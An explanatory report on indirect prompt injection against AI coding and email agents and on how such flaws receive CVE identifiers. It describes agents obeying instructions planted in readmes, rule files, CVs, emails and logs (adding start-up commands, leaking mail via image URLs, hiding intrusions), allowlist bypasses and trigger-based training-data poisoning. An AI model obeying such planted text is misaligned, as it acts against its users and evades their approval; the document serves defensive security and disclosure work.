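# Classifying and disclosing security flaws in AI agents that act on untrusted content

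## How agents are attacked through what they read, and how flaws get identifiers

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, change files or send messages. The best-known kind is the coding agent, which reads a software project's files, plans a change, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, often with nobody watching. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Your AI, My Shell* that more than 15 million developers were using GitHub Copilot by early 2025, and that Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, gained over a million users in less than two years.

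Agents read web pages, emails, bug reports and other people's code. This is untrusted content, meaning any text an agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. An attacker can hide instructions in it, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. When a researcher reports a case, the supplier (the company or project that makes the product) may fix it, publish a warning and give the flaw a public identifier. The supplier may instead reply that the product works as intended, because the user allowed the agent to act.

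Public warnings about agents are no longer rare. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. Its 2026 report counts 57 published advisories for n8n, a tool for automating workflows, and 22 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with fewer for AutoGPT, Dify and Roo-Code, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. These counts are a poor measure of danger because they rise with a project's willingness to publish, and a supplier that treats every report as intended behaviour would publish no advisories.

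### The model and the software around it

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot do anything to a computer by itself. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions.

In a typical round of an agent's work, the harness combines the supplier's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and whatever the agent has read so far into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model returns more text, which may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format to take an action such as running a command or writing to a file. The harness recognises the call and checks whether the current permissions allow the action. If so, it carries out the action and appends the result to the text for the next round. A sizeable task takes many rounds, and every file the agent opens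 stays in the text that the model works from.

The model proposes actions, and the harness controls whether they run. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* places the approval logic, tool permissions, file path limits and output handling in the harness. In a workflow where no person checks each step, only the harness can stop a bad proposal from becoming a command that runs. The harness is therefore the security boundary, the separation that a supplier undertakes to enforce.

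A sentence in a stranger's file can lead a model to make a bad proposal because of how the model receives text. Standing instructions, the user's request and the file all arrive as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Developers can put labels around the parts, but these labels are also tokens in that sequence.

Security people compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison does harm, as he explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model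 has no separate channel for input, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that calculation does not distinguish data from instructions.

In his example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score each CV against the job requirements, then supplies the CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. If the model follows that line, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction, even though he never had access to the system.

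Developers can lower the odds that an attack succeeds by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, marking outside text as such, or scanning for known attack phrases. Scanning is the weakest of these measures because an attacker can always rephrase. David C thinks such measures may never bring the odds to zero, and he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts the standard term "confused deputy", which means a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only limit the damage, and should plan as though the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. This rule is pessimistic, but tests on agents give reason to take it seriously.

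### Instructions planted in the reading matter

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attackers were the chatbots' own users. They got chatbots to ignore their restrictions or reveal their hidden instructions, and any victim was the chatbot's operator.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. Suppliers had begun to connect models to search engines, email and other programs, so an attacker could leave text where a model would find it instead of talking to the model directly. The paper showed working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications that the team had built.

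Much of the paper catalogues ways to deliver malicious instructions, and the catalogue is still relevant. An attacker can put instructions on a web page and use ordinary search-engine tricks to push the page up the results. The instructions can be invisible to human readers; Bing Chat, running in a browser sidebar, picked up hidden text on the open page. The attacker can also email someone whose assistant reads the inbox, place the text in a code repository that others import, or get a user to copy and paste it. A short instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one.

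Greshake and colleagues classified the possible harms using categories from conventional computer security, including data theft, fraud, intrusion, and messages that spread themselves from one email assistant to the next. They argued that having a model process outside text resembles running a stranger's code. Their account was partly a forecast in early 2023, because their demonstrations were qualitative and most products could do little more than search and write. They expected the danger to grow as models gained tools and operated with less supervision.

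Liu and colleagues tested two coding agents with command-line access, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, using models from 2025. They put the hostile text into rule files, which developers download to tell a coding agent what conventions to follow. They took 314 harmful commands, covering 70 known attack techniques, from a public library of security tests and described them in neutral technical language. Then they gave each agent ordinary coding work in a project that contained a doctored file and recorded whether the commands ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

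Two features of the set-up raise those figures. The researchers set the agents to run commands without asking, on the ground that many developers work this way. Using a rule file also favours the attacker, because the file's purpose is to instruct the agent; the same words in a source-code comment might be less effective. In addition, the models are more than a year old. The figures are good evidence that the attack works under a common configuration, but weak evidence about an agent whose user reads and approves every command. How much difference that user makes depends on what approval involves, which varies considerably between products.

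### Forms of permission

The broadest form is the trust dialog, in which the user says whether they trust a folder's contents, usually once, when opening it. Approval covers files the user has not looked at and, in many products, files added later. The dialog is useful only if the harness does nothing risky before the user answers. Liu and colleagues cite flaws in coding tools, since acknowledged by the suppliers, that let an attacker's commands run before any dialog appeared.

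An approval prompt is much narrower. The harness stops and asks permission for one action, normally showing the command or the edit so the user can see what is about to happen. A long task can produce dozens of prompts, nearly all of them harmless, and people get into the habit of pressing yes. The prompt also may not show everything that will run. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can steer an agent into writing a malicious script, and a later prompt to run that script may show little more than a file name.

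Most coding agents let the user keep an allowlist of commands that the harness runs without asking for approval. Typical entries are commands that only display information. Allowlists rely on a command's name determining what it does, and attackers have found ways around that. OWASP's report covers a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker alter the environment in which commands ran, so that a harmless-looking allowed command delivered the attacker's code. Because the command was on the allowlist, it ran without the approval prompt at which someone might have noticed the attack.

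Automatic approval removes permission prompts for whole classes of action, or for all actions. Developers turn it on because an agent that stops every minute isn't very useful.

The harness stores all these choices in settings files. Some are in the user's home directory, and others are in the project folder so that a team can share one configuration. A person who downloads a repository may therefore also download somebody else's permissions. Since a coding agent edits files in the project folder, it may also be able to change the file that limits what it can do. The harness may have no way to determine whether a stored permission came from the user, a stranger who wrote the repository, or the agent itself.

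Settings files often list outside tools too, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that a harness uses to connect to separate programs, called MCP servers, that offer tools and data. Whatever an MCP server returns becomes part of the model's input, like anything else the agent reads. If a server runs locally, its settings entry contains the command that starts it on the user's machine.

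Some widely used safety advice depends on these permissions being effective. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak secrets after a single planted instruction. Meta built on this warning with its "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of these properties without human approval. The rule is sensible, but its protection depends on how meaningful the approval is, and a person who accepted a trust dialog last month provides little oversight of what the agent does now.

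### A repository with an instruction in its readme

In a hypothetical example, a developer downloads a public repository and opens the folder in a coding agent. She answers yes to a trust dialog, then asks the agent to get the project running.

The agent reads the readme, the file that normally explains how to install and use a project. Among the ordinary steps is an instruction to add a start-up command to the project's settings file. The harness runs the start-up commands in this file whenever someone opens the folder. The instruction looks like the steps around it, and the model proposes the edit. The harness allows edits inside the project folder without asking for approval, so it adds the command. When the developer opens the folder again the next morning, the harness runs the attacker's command with all the rights of her account.

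No step in this sequence is obviously broken. Readmes are supposed to contain set-up instructions, and a coding agent that refused to follow them would be of little use. The harness applied its rules as written. The developer said yes to a question about a folder, but she was never asked about the command.

Most people would assign blame differently if details of the story changed, even if the attacker did the same thing. Perhaps the harness did show her the edit, and she approved it with or without reading it. Perhaps she had turned on automatic approval weeks before. Perhaps the supplier had promised in its documentation that the agent could never change its own settings file, but the edit went through anyway.

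### From a report to a database entry

A researcher who discovers that the agent behaves this way normally follows coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately to the supplier and waiting to publish until it is fixed or an agreed period ends. If the supplier accepts the report, it will usually want a CVE ID, the public identifier that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives to a single vulnerability. The program defines a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to do harm, or a set of conditions that allows a breach of a security policy.

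Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign most identifiers, each within a scope authorised by the program. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the CNA with the most fitting scope the first opportunity to assign an identifier. For the agent in the example, that would normally be its supplier, if the supplier is a CNA. The supplier would then be the first to decide whether its own product has a flaw. It knows the product best, but it also has the most to lose from confirming a flaw.

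The supplier's decision can be challenged. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign an ID or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root, which is an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root directs another CNA to assign the ID. If the flaw is still private and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher must use a dispute procedure.

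Many agent projects are small, and their makers may not be CNAs. Requests then go to a CNA of last resort, such as the one run by MITRE, the US non-profit that also serves as the program's secretariat. MITRE prefers the supplier to make the request, but it will accept one from the discoverer if the supplier refuses or cannot be reached and MITRE finds the claim unique and valid. For such a request, MITRE asks for the product, the version, the type of problem, a description and a public reference. It considers a severity score helpful but optional.

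The CNA then publishes a CVE record, a short entry that contains much the same information. Its main use is to give the flaw a shared name, so that the supplier, the researcher and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Scanning software also depends on these records, because it compares the versions installed on a company's machines with the versions listed as affected. A company that relies on such scans will probably miss a flaw that has no record, even if blog posts describe it.

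The record should also carry a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw. Developers and makers of testing tools use these labels to see which mistakes recur. Many records also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on properties such as how an attacker reaches the product and whether a user has to do something first. Security teams with hundreds of pending updates use the scores to decide which to install first. Flaws in agents can receive the maximum score. Google's advisory on a flaw in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, lists a score of 10.0.

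The record then passes from the CVE list into the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs and many companies treat as their reference copy. For years, NIST's analysts aimed to add details to every record, chiefly severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST gave up that aim in April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog remained even though staff completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, far more than in any earlier year. NIST now prioritizes the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. It still lists the others, but marks them "lowest priority" and schedules analysis of them only if someone requests it and staff have time. The volume keeps rising, and *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 67,000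 CVEs were published in 2026 by 18 September.

NIST also announced that it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. For flaws in agents, this may be the more important change, because the CNA is often the supplier. For many of these flaws, the supplier now decides whether a vulnerability exists, describes it, chooses the label and sets the score. Nobody in government reviews the result unless someone requests it, whereas an outside opinion used to be routine, at least in principle.

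### Where the flaw lies, and whether permission removes it

People who agree on the facts of the readme case can still disagree about whether it deserves a CVE ID, partly because they locate the flaw in different places. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and concluded that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". He placed the vulnerabilities in how the harness determined what to trust. On this view, the readme case has a clear defect (the harness lets a file that launches programs be changed without asking for approval) and a clear fix. David C, by contrast, calls prompt injection its own class of vulnerability, caused by the model's failure to separate instructions from data. That failure has no known fix and affects every product built on such a model.

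The choice matters in practice because a CVE record has to name an affected product, and readers use it to find the version that fixes the problem. That format works easily for a missing check in a harness but hardly at all for a property of all current language models.

The parties also disagree about what the developer agreed to. The supplier can say, with some justification, that she declared the folder trustworthy, that the documentation explained what this meant, and that no software can protect people from content they have vouched for. She can reply that she agreed to work on a project and had no idea that a paragraph in a readme could cause a program to run on her machine the next day. If her permission covers that outcome, the product did what she allowed and there is no vulnerability to identify. If it doesn't, the attacker got something that neither she nor the supplier meant to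 give him, which is what people ordinarily mean by a vulnerability.

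## What the CVE rules require when the product is an agent

The CVE Program's rules for CNAs are supposed to settle disagreements like the one over the readme, though hardly any of them were written with agents in mind. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. It does not mention prompt injection, and it mentions artificial intelligence only to rule out special treatment for it.

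In the CVE rules, "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, and "MAY" lets the CNA decide. Most of the rules for deciding whether a vulnerability exists use "SHOULD", so a supplier can depart from them without clearly breaking a rule.

### The definition and what the attacker gains

The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers both exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability and conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and a flaw needs to meet only one of these criteria.

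The harm in the readme case is clear enough, but it is harder to say whether the product has a weakness, because the supplier can describe free editing inside the project folder as the feature people wanted.

The policy alternative partly avoids that argument. If the supplier's documentation says that the agent can never change its own settings, the edit violates an explicit policy and the supplier has little basis for disputing it. Otherwise, the researcher must rely on an implicit policy, such as one that text written by a stranger must not start programs on the reader's computer. Most users probably assume something like this, but the rules leave violations of implicit policies to the CNA's judgment, and the CNA is often the supplier.

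Rule 4.1.2 adds that CNAs should not find a vulnerability unless there is a security impact, such as an increase in the attacker's access. Misleading the agent may not have increased the attacker's access, even though it led to his program running on someone else's machine, because he wrote the whole repository and could have put the start-up command in its settings file himself. If the harness would have run that command as soon as the developer trusted the folder, he gained nothing by misleading the agent.

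That is a good argument for the supplier, but it depends on the product. Some harnesses might ask the user about any start-up commands that arrive with a folder, and the agent's later edit would bypass that check. The argument also fails if the hostile text came from someone who cannot write to the folder, such as a stranger whose bug report the agent reads. A researcher who reports such a flaw should therefore explain what the attacker could have done without the agent.

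A CVE record of the attack would have to name the agent, not the hostile readme, as the affected product, because Rule 4.1.7 bars CNAs from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule that they should accept a supplier's denial. This makes sense because suppliers have little reason to admit to nonexistent flaws and plenty of reason to deny some real ones. Under a related rule, CNAs are to agree when a supplier changes a default setting to address a vulnerability. A supplier that quietly changes the behaviour and calls it an improvement admits much less. The CVE Program (2022) notes in its dispute policy that a patch for a bug does not prove that a vulnerability existed.

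### Whose change was it?

Until recently, the CVE program had not settled whether insecure default settings could receive CVE IDs. The 8 January notes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the program, list a vote on letting CNAs assign IDs for such settings as a topic for a future meeting. The August 2026 edition of the rules expanded the guidance.

CNAs should now treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or causes security behaviour that is surprising or poorly documented. They may decide otherwise about defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Before deciding, they must make a reasonable effort to understand the default and should consider the documentation, general knowledge and common uses of the product.

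Developers know that a coding agent edits project files, but far fewer would expect that one of those files can launch a program the next time they open the folder, and that the agent can write to that file without asking. Even if the supplier documented both facts, describing them on separate pages of a manual doesn't warn developers what happens when the features combine. The readme case therefore fits the rule on surprising defaults fairly well.

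Rule 4.1.13 also allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities because of "sociotechnical" changes, such as the change in attitudes to protocols that send data unencrypted. Someone could make a similar argument about agents. Letting an editor write to its own settings file was unremarkable when a person typed every change, but it became dangerous once the editor began following instructions in readmes.

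The supplier's best answer is rule 4.1.3.5, which advises CNAs against finding a vulnerability in well-documented or commonly understood changes to the default set-up "made by an authorized user". The rule would have covered the change if the developer had turned on automatic approval herself after reading a clear warning.

Adding the start-up command also changed the configuration, so the supplier can argue that the same rule covers the agent's edit. That argument depends largely on whether a change by a misled agent counts as a change by an authorized user. The rules capitalise terms that the program's glossary defines, and "authorized user" is in lower case, which suggests that the glossary doesn't define it.

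The supplier sees the agent as the developer's tool. It worked under her account, in a folder she had trusted, on a task she had set, and the operating system could not distinguish its edit from one of hers. On this view, if she delegated the set-up, she also authorised the steps it required.

The researcher can reply that she authorised a task and the attacker chose the step. Cross-site request forgery, an older web flaw, supports this reading. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The request carries the visitor's credentials, but security people treat the flaw as a vulnerability in the site that accepts it, because the visitor never decided to send it. By contrast, someone who copies a command from a web page and pastes it into a terminal has made the change herself, and security people don't treat that as a vulnerability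 in the terminal. A misled agent falls somewhere between these cases.

The researcher's argument is stronger, at least when the developer never saw the edit. Many attacks run under the victim's account. If using that account were enough to make a change the victim's own, the exception would cover ordinary malicious configuration changes that nobody thinks the user made. The supplier's reading becomes much stronger if the harness showed the developer the command and she approved it.

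### Imperfect defences and missing fixes

Rule 4.1.6 covers detection and other defences that are bound to fail sometimes. CNAs should not treat a bypass of such a defence as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

A scanner that looks for hostile instructions is clearly a defence of this type. If the readme's wording gets past it, the rule weighs against assigning an ID. Training a model to give priority to the operator's instructions probably falls under the rule too, although the text does not mention training. A permission check in the harness is different because it is ordinary software that can block every edit to a particular file, so a gap in it is a specific flaw. The rule therefore favours CVE records about the harness, even if the problem began with the model's mistake.

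The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques is somewhat open to interpretation because the rule gives no threshold for ineffectiveness. Someone could reasonably call a model's training ineffective if it fails as often as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

A supplier cannot refuse to assign a CVE ID simply because the product uses AI, since Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to base assignment decisions solely on the type of technology. When the CVE Program announced an earlier version of this rule in 2024, its secretariat explained that nothing was automatically excluded, including AI. Suppliers can still define their scope by the kind of harm. OpenAI (2025), for instance, covers technical security vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

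Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix is available. In *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, Keller writes that prompt injection cases typically get no ID because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a discrete defect that someone can patch. That may describe what CNAs do, but under the rules a supplier that wants to refuse an ID has to argue that its product has no vulnerability, not just that it can't fix the problem.

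### One identifier or many

Suppose a CNA accepts the readme case. The attack depended on three failures: the model followed the hostile instruction, the harness allowed the edit, and the harness later ran the new command without the user's approval. The supplier might stop the attack by changing how the harness handles either the edit or the command.

CNAs should assign different IDs to flaws that the supplier can fix independently, but they must give only one ID to flaws that depend entirely on each other. The example in rule 4.1.10 is a memory error that occurs only after a particular arithmetic error. The steps in the readme attack look similar, since the edit does no harm until the harness runs the command. If the CNA cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID. One record for the readme case therefore seems right, though a CNA could justify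 two if each gap also allowed some other attack.

When several agents have the same problem, the number of CVE IDs depends on whether they share the vulnerable code. If they do, for example because they all include the same open-source harness, they must share one ID. If each supplier made the same mistake in its own code, each product should get its own ID.

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. It fits shared formats such as MCP. If there is a secure way to use the format, the CNA must assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable implementation. If there isn't, the CNA must assign a single ID for the problem. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate IDs.

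The same test can be applied to the language model, at least where the model and the agent are separate products. If there is no secure way to use a model, as David C's account of prompt injection might suggest, a single CVE ID would cover an enormous range of products under the rule. That record would be almost useless to a company trying to work out which of its machines need an update.

His advice to limit the damage suggests a different answer. If a harness that asks before changing its settings counts as a secure way to use an unreliable model, each agent without such a check gets a separate ID. "Secure" would then mean that the damage is contained even when the model is fooled. That may be looser than the rule's intended meaning, but it produces records that people can act on.

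### The supplier's first refusal

A supplier CNA has the first opportunity to assign a CVE ID, which the CVE Program calls the right of first refusal. In its 2024 announcement, the program noted that this also gives the CNA the first opportunity not to assign one, and encouraged companies to become CNAs so that they could "control the message".

One reason to let the supplier go first is that it knows its product, and another is that many reports are poor. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, some participants complained of findings made without considering a product's trust or threat model, meaning its assumptions about whom to trust and which attacks to resist. A supplier that receives many such reports will sometimes be right to answer that its agent works as intended.

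What happens after an unhelpful answer depends mainly on whether the flaw is already public.

| State of the flaw | Supplier's response | Next step under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Refuses, has announced in advance that it will not assign, or stays silent for 72 hours | A Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root directs another CNA to assign within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
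| Private | Determines that no vulnerability exists | The researcher must use the dispute procedure |
| Private | Accepts the vulnerability but chooses not to assign | The researcher may ask a CNA of last resort; a researcher who is a CNA with suitable scope may assign directly |
| Private | Does not answer | The rules require a "timely" response but set no number of hours |

A supplier that publishes a policy of never assigning CVE IDs for prompt injection has arguably refused in advance. If the flaw is public, the question would then go to a Root without the 72-hour wait.

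The August 2026 edition also made it harder for suppliers to use their right of first refusal to silence researchers. A CNA must offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing its record. A supplier that accepts reports only under a confidentiality agreement may effectively waive its right of first refusal.

Suppliers that are not CNAs have a weaker position. According to the 2024 announcement, the program would not contact them to offer first refusal, although the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* gives them 72 hours to arrange an ID through a CNA of their choice.

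Under Rule 4.4.3, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an ID, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. A supplier that found the readme case difficult would therefore give it an ID. But the rule doesn't apply when a supplier is certain its product works as designed, and the supplier judges its own certainty. The CVE rules also advise CNAs to consult others about unusual decisions, which would be useful here.

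### Disputes

Under the CVE Program's (2022) dispute procedure, the researcher first submits a written rationale to the same CNA that refused, preferably with evidence such as engineering findings or the product's security policy. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge it and then five more to decide. The CNA can take longer, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, the researcher may escalate the dispute to the Root.

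A researcher who disagrees with the outcome can also appeal to the Root, then to a Top-Level Root, which oversees Roots. Each follows the same steps. The Council of Roots may hear or decline a last appeal, and its decision is final.

Even without extensions, a private report could spend eight business days with the supplier and another eight with the Root. For a public flaw, the supplier's silence and the Root's direction could together take about six days. This gives an impatient researcher a reason to publish first, even though the program's members mostly favour private reporting.

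The procedure also works poorly when a supplier refuses to assign an ID, because it was written mainly with existing records in mind. A successful dispute normally ends with the CNA changing the record, but in these cases the researcher has no record to change. MITRE, whose roles include Top-Level Root, finds that disputes after publication are more common than disputes over whether a vulnerability exists in the first place.

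The CVE Board (2026) discussed a dispute of the less common kind in January. The minutes do not name the parties or the product, so the case may not have involved AI. A supplier had received a report of an issue that it did not at first consider a vulnerability. Another CNA sided with the researcher and filed a dispute with MITRE, which put the two CNAs in contact. They disagreed about whether the issue was a vulnerability, and the review needed more time so that the researcher and the software's open-source maintainer could contribute. The CNA that filed the dispute eventually published a CVE record.

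The supplier's denial therefore did not prevent a CVE record, but the researcher had another CNA to argue the case. Someone working alone might have given up. Board members acknowledged that researchers often cannot see how a CNA reaches its decision, and that disputes take place largely in email threads that are hard to track.

The minutes also record a clarification that the 72-hour period begins only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the initial report is made. This is hard to reconcile with the written rule for public flaws, under which the Root makes its determination after the supplier's 72 hours. If the clarification applies to public flaws too, the period never begins for a supplier that never makes a determination. The August edition lists no change to this step.

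If the two sides still disagree, the dispute may end in a record with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The 2022 policy also allows a CNA of last resort to publish a record with the tag already attached when people agree that a bug exists but not that it is a vulnerability. If the supplier is a CNA, the CNA of last resort must confer with it first.

The CVE Board (2025) debated in October how to handle permanently disputed records. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions. Others preferred to show both sides and let readers decide based on how they use the product. The second approach suits agents well, because a company that runs an agent unattended on strangers' code may care greatly about behaviour that another company would never encounter.

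### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to provide more specific guidance since 2024. According to the CVE Board's notes, the program's AI Working Group grew out of a few informal meetings after a vulnerability management conference. By January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should receive CVE IDs. It published a blog post on 18 February (CVE Board, 2025), and the Board later heard that the post had received very little feedback.

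In October 2025 the group presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The Board's minutes specifically mention prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, which can let a doctored file run code. The aim was to clarify when such problems should get a CVE ID. The group emphasised that most of them arise in applications built on models rather than in the models themselves.

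Board members wanted precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit. They had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They also liked a proposal to put case studies on the CVE website, which might have been the most useful part for anyone facing a case like the readme.

The group does not appear to have published the playbook in the year since, so its criteria remain unknown. The notes of the July 2026 forum do not mention the playbook, but that forum was about using AI to find flaws, so its omission is not surprising.

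According to Keller's second-hand account, the group's early thinking was that a prompt injection generally should not receive an ID if it merely gets past detection, but can receive one if it produces a familiar security weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data. This agrees with rule 4.1.6 and with the group's emphasis on applications. A readme that only tricks a chatbot into saying something its filter should have blocked would get no ID, while one that leads an agent to install a start-up command probably could.

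Keller's summary and the Board's minutes do not mention that the user had given the agent permission to act, which is the fact suppliers rely on most. If a playbook does not address permission, the CNA would still have to decide whether the developer, by answering yes to a question about a folder, had also permitted the command that ran the next morning.

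## The view that the flaw lies in the software around the model

The AI Working Group's emphasis on applications matches a view common among professional attackers of agents. In this view, the hostile text is a way to deliver the attack, and the vulnerability is whatever the harness then lets the fooled model do. In the readme case, the vulnerability is that the harness allowed an unapproved edit to the settings file. The readme was one way to exploit that flaw, and there could be others.

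### The bug is what the model can do next

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, used to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025), he argues that around 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application allows the model to do with output that an attacker has influenced. The figure is his impression rather than a count of cases.

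His example is an assistant that answers questions about the user's email. It reads messages from strangers by design, so an attacker can always get text in front of the model. Suppose a message tells the assistant to send the attacker a summary of the user's email. If the application displays remote images automatically, the model can write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains the summary, which the user's browser sends when it loads the image. If the assistant can send email, it can email the summary to the attacker. If it can open web pages, it can put the summary in the address of a page the attacker controls.

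Thacker proposes a separate fix for each leak. The application can load images only from a short list of trusted sites and ask the user before sending any email. It can also restrict web requests to addresses the user has supplied, so that the model cannot construct one that carries data out. These fixes keep the user's mail inside the application, although they don't make the model harder to fool. Thacker also recommends adding a line to the standing instructions that tells the model to disregard commands in emails, but he says attackers can usually get past it.

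That contrast is the best argument for the view. Both failures were necessary to expose the mail, since a model that never followed strangers' instructions would also have kept it private. Thacker calls the application's failure the root cause because it is the one a developer can reliably remove. The security writer Daniel Miessler disputes this conclusion. Thacker's reason is more practical than causal, but it suits a catalogue meant to tell people what to update.

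This view also affects how many flaws are counted. Thacker complains that some companies close reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, which costs researchers money and leaves bugs unfixed. The CVE rules support his complaint, because they recommend separate IDs for flaws that the supplier can fix independently. The email assistant would get three records. If the flaw were prompt injection itself, the assistant might get one, and a customer could not tell whether an update that blocked remote images had also stopped the outgoing mail. Thacker asks researchers to name their reports after the effect, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

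Thacker makes an exception for applications in which the model's judgment is the whole product. For example, an AI analyst might read a company's security logs and raise alerts. An intruder who can get text into the logs can tell the model to ignore the intrusion. The harness has no dangerous action to block, because the analyst simply raises no alert, as it does for most log entries. A person could check all its decisions, but that would remove most of the reason for using it. Thacker would call prompt injection a vulnerability in this case. He expects developers to reduce the risk with better instructions, filters and training, and to accept what remains.

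A developer may have more options than Thacker allows. For example, fixed rules could raise an alert for the most serious events regardless of the model's conclusion. But many products resemble the log analyst. The recruiter's model in David C's example causes harm by recommending the wrong candidate, which no permission check would detect. If companies let models make more decisions of this kind, Thacker's 5% will grow.

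Thacker's exception fits awkwardly with the CVE rules. A log analyst is a detection tool, and rule 4.1.6 advises CNAs against treating a bypass of an imperfect detector as a vulnerability. His clearest example of prompt injection as a vulnerability might therefore get no CVE ID, unless the CNA found the whole detection technique fundamentally ineffective.

### NVIDIA's two questions

Thacker writes about bug reports. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes much of the software that runs AI models, reaches a similar position by considering the purpose of a CVE record. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a model as a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until other software loads it. That software handles the sessions, data and access controls, and NVIDIA argues that vulnerabilities belong there.

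It proposes two questions for anyone who wants to assign a CVE ID to a model:

1. Did the model fail at the job it was built for, and did that failure breach security?
2. Is the problem peculiar to this one model, so that an ID would help its users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Prompt injection seems to fit that view, since the model is working as built and every current model has the same weakness.

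NVIDIA supports the argument with a comparison to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through a carelessly written application. The database works as designed, so the record names the application. David C's objection to comparisons with SQL applies to how the flaw should be fixed, but the comparison is still a reasonable guide to which party the record should name.

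The answer to the first question also depends on how broadly one describes the model's function. A model that follows instructions in a malicious readme has not failed if its function is to continue text. Following them looks much more like a failure if the supplier trained the model to put the operator's instructions first and advertises that it does so.

The second question goes beyond the CVE rules, which do not require a flaw to be unique to one product and sometimes call for many products to share a single ID. NVIDIA's argument is about usefulness, and it is reasonable, because a company could do little with a record that covered every language model.

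NVIDIA's exception follows from the same reasoning. Someone who adds malicious examples to a model's training data can produce weights that misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. That defect is in one specific file, which users can identify and replace, so a CVE ID might help them. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where the data and files came from. The exception does not cover model files that run hostile code while loading, because that fault is in the file format or the program that loads the file.

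Researchers have found many flaws where NVIDIA recommends looking. On 5 August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. According to a blog post, *Black Hat 2026* (2026), the affected frameworks included LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. The title of their talk included the phrase "post-injection exploitation", so they assumed the model had already been fooled and studied what came next.

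### Novee's attacks on three coding agents

Elad Meged of Novee spoke at the same conference that day. He had attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own public code repositories. Because these companies build the agents themselves, he avoided the usual reply that a careless customer had set the product up badly.

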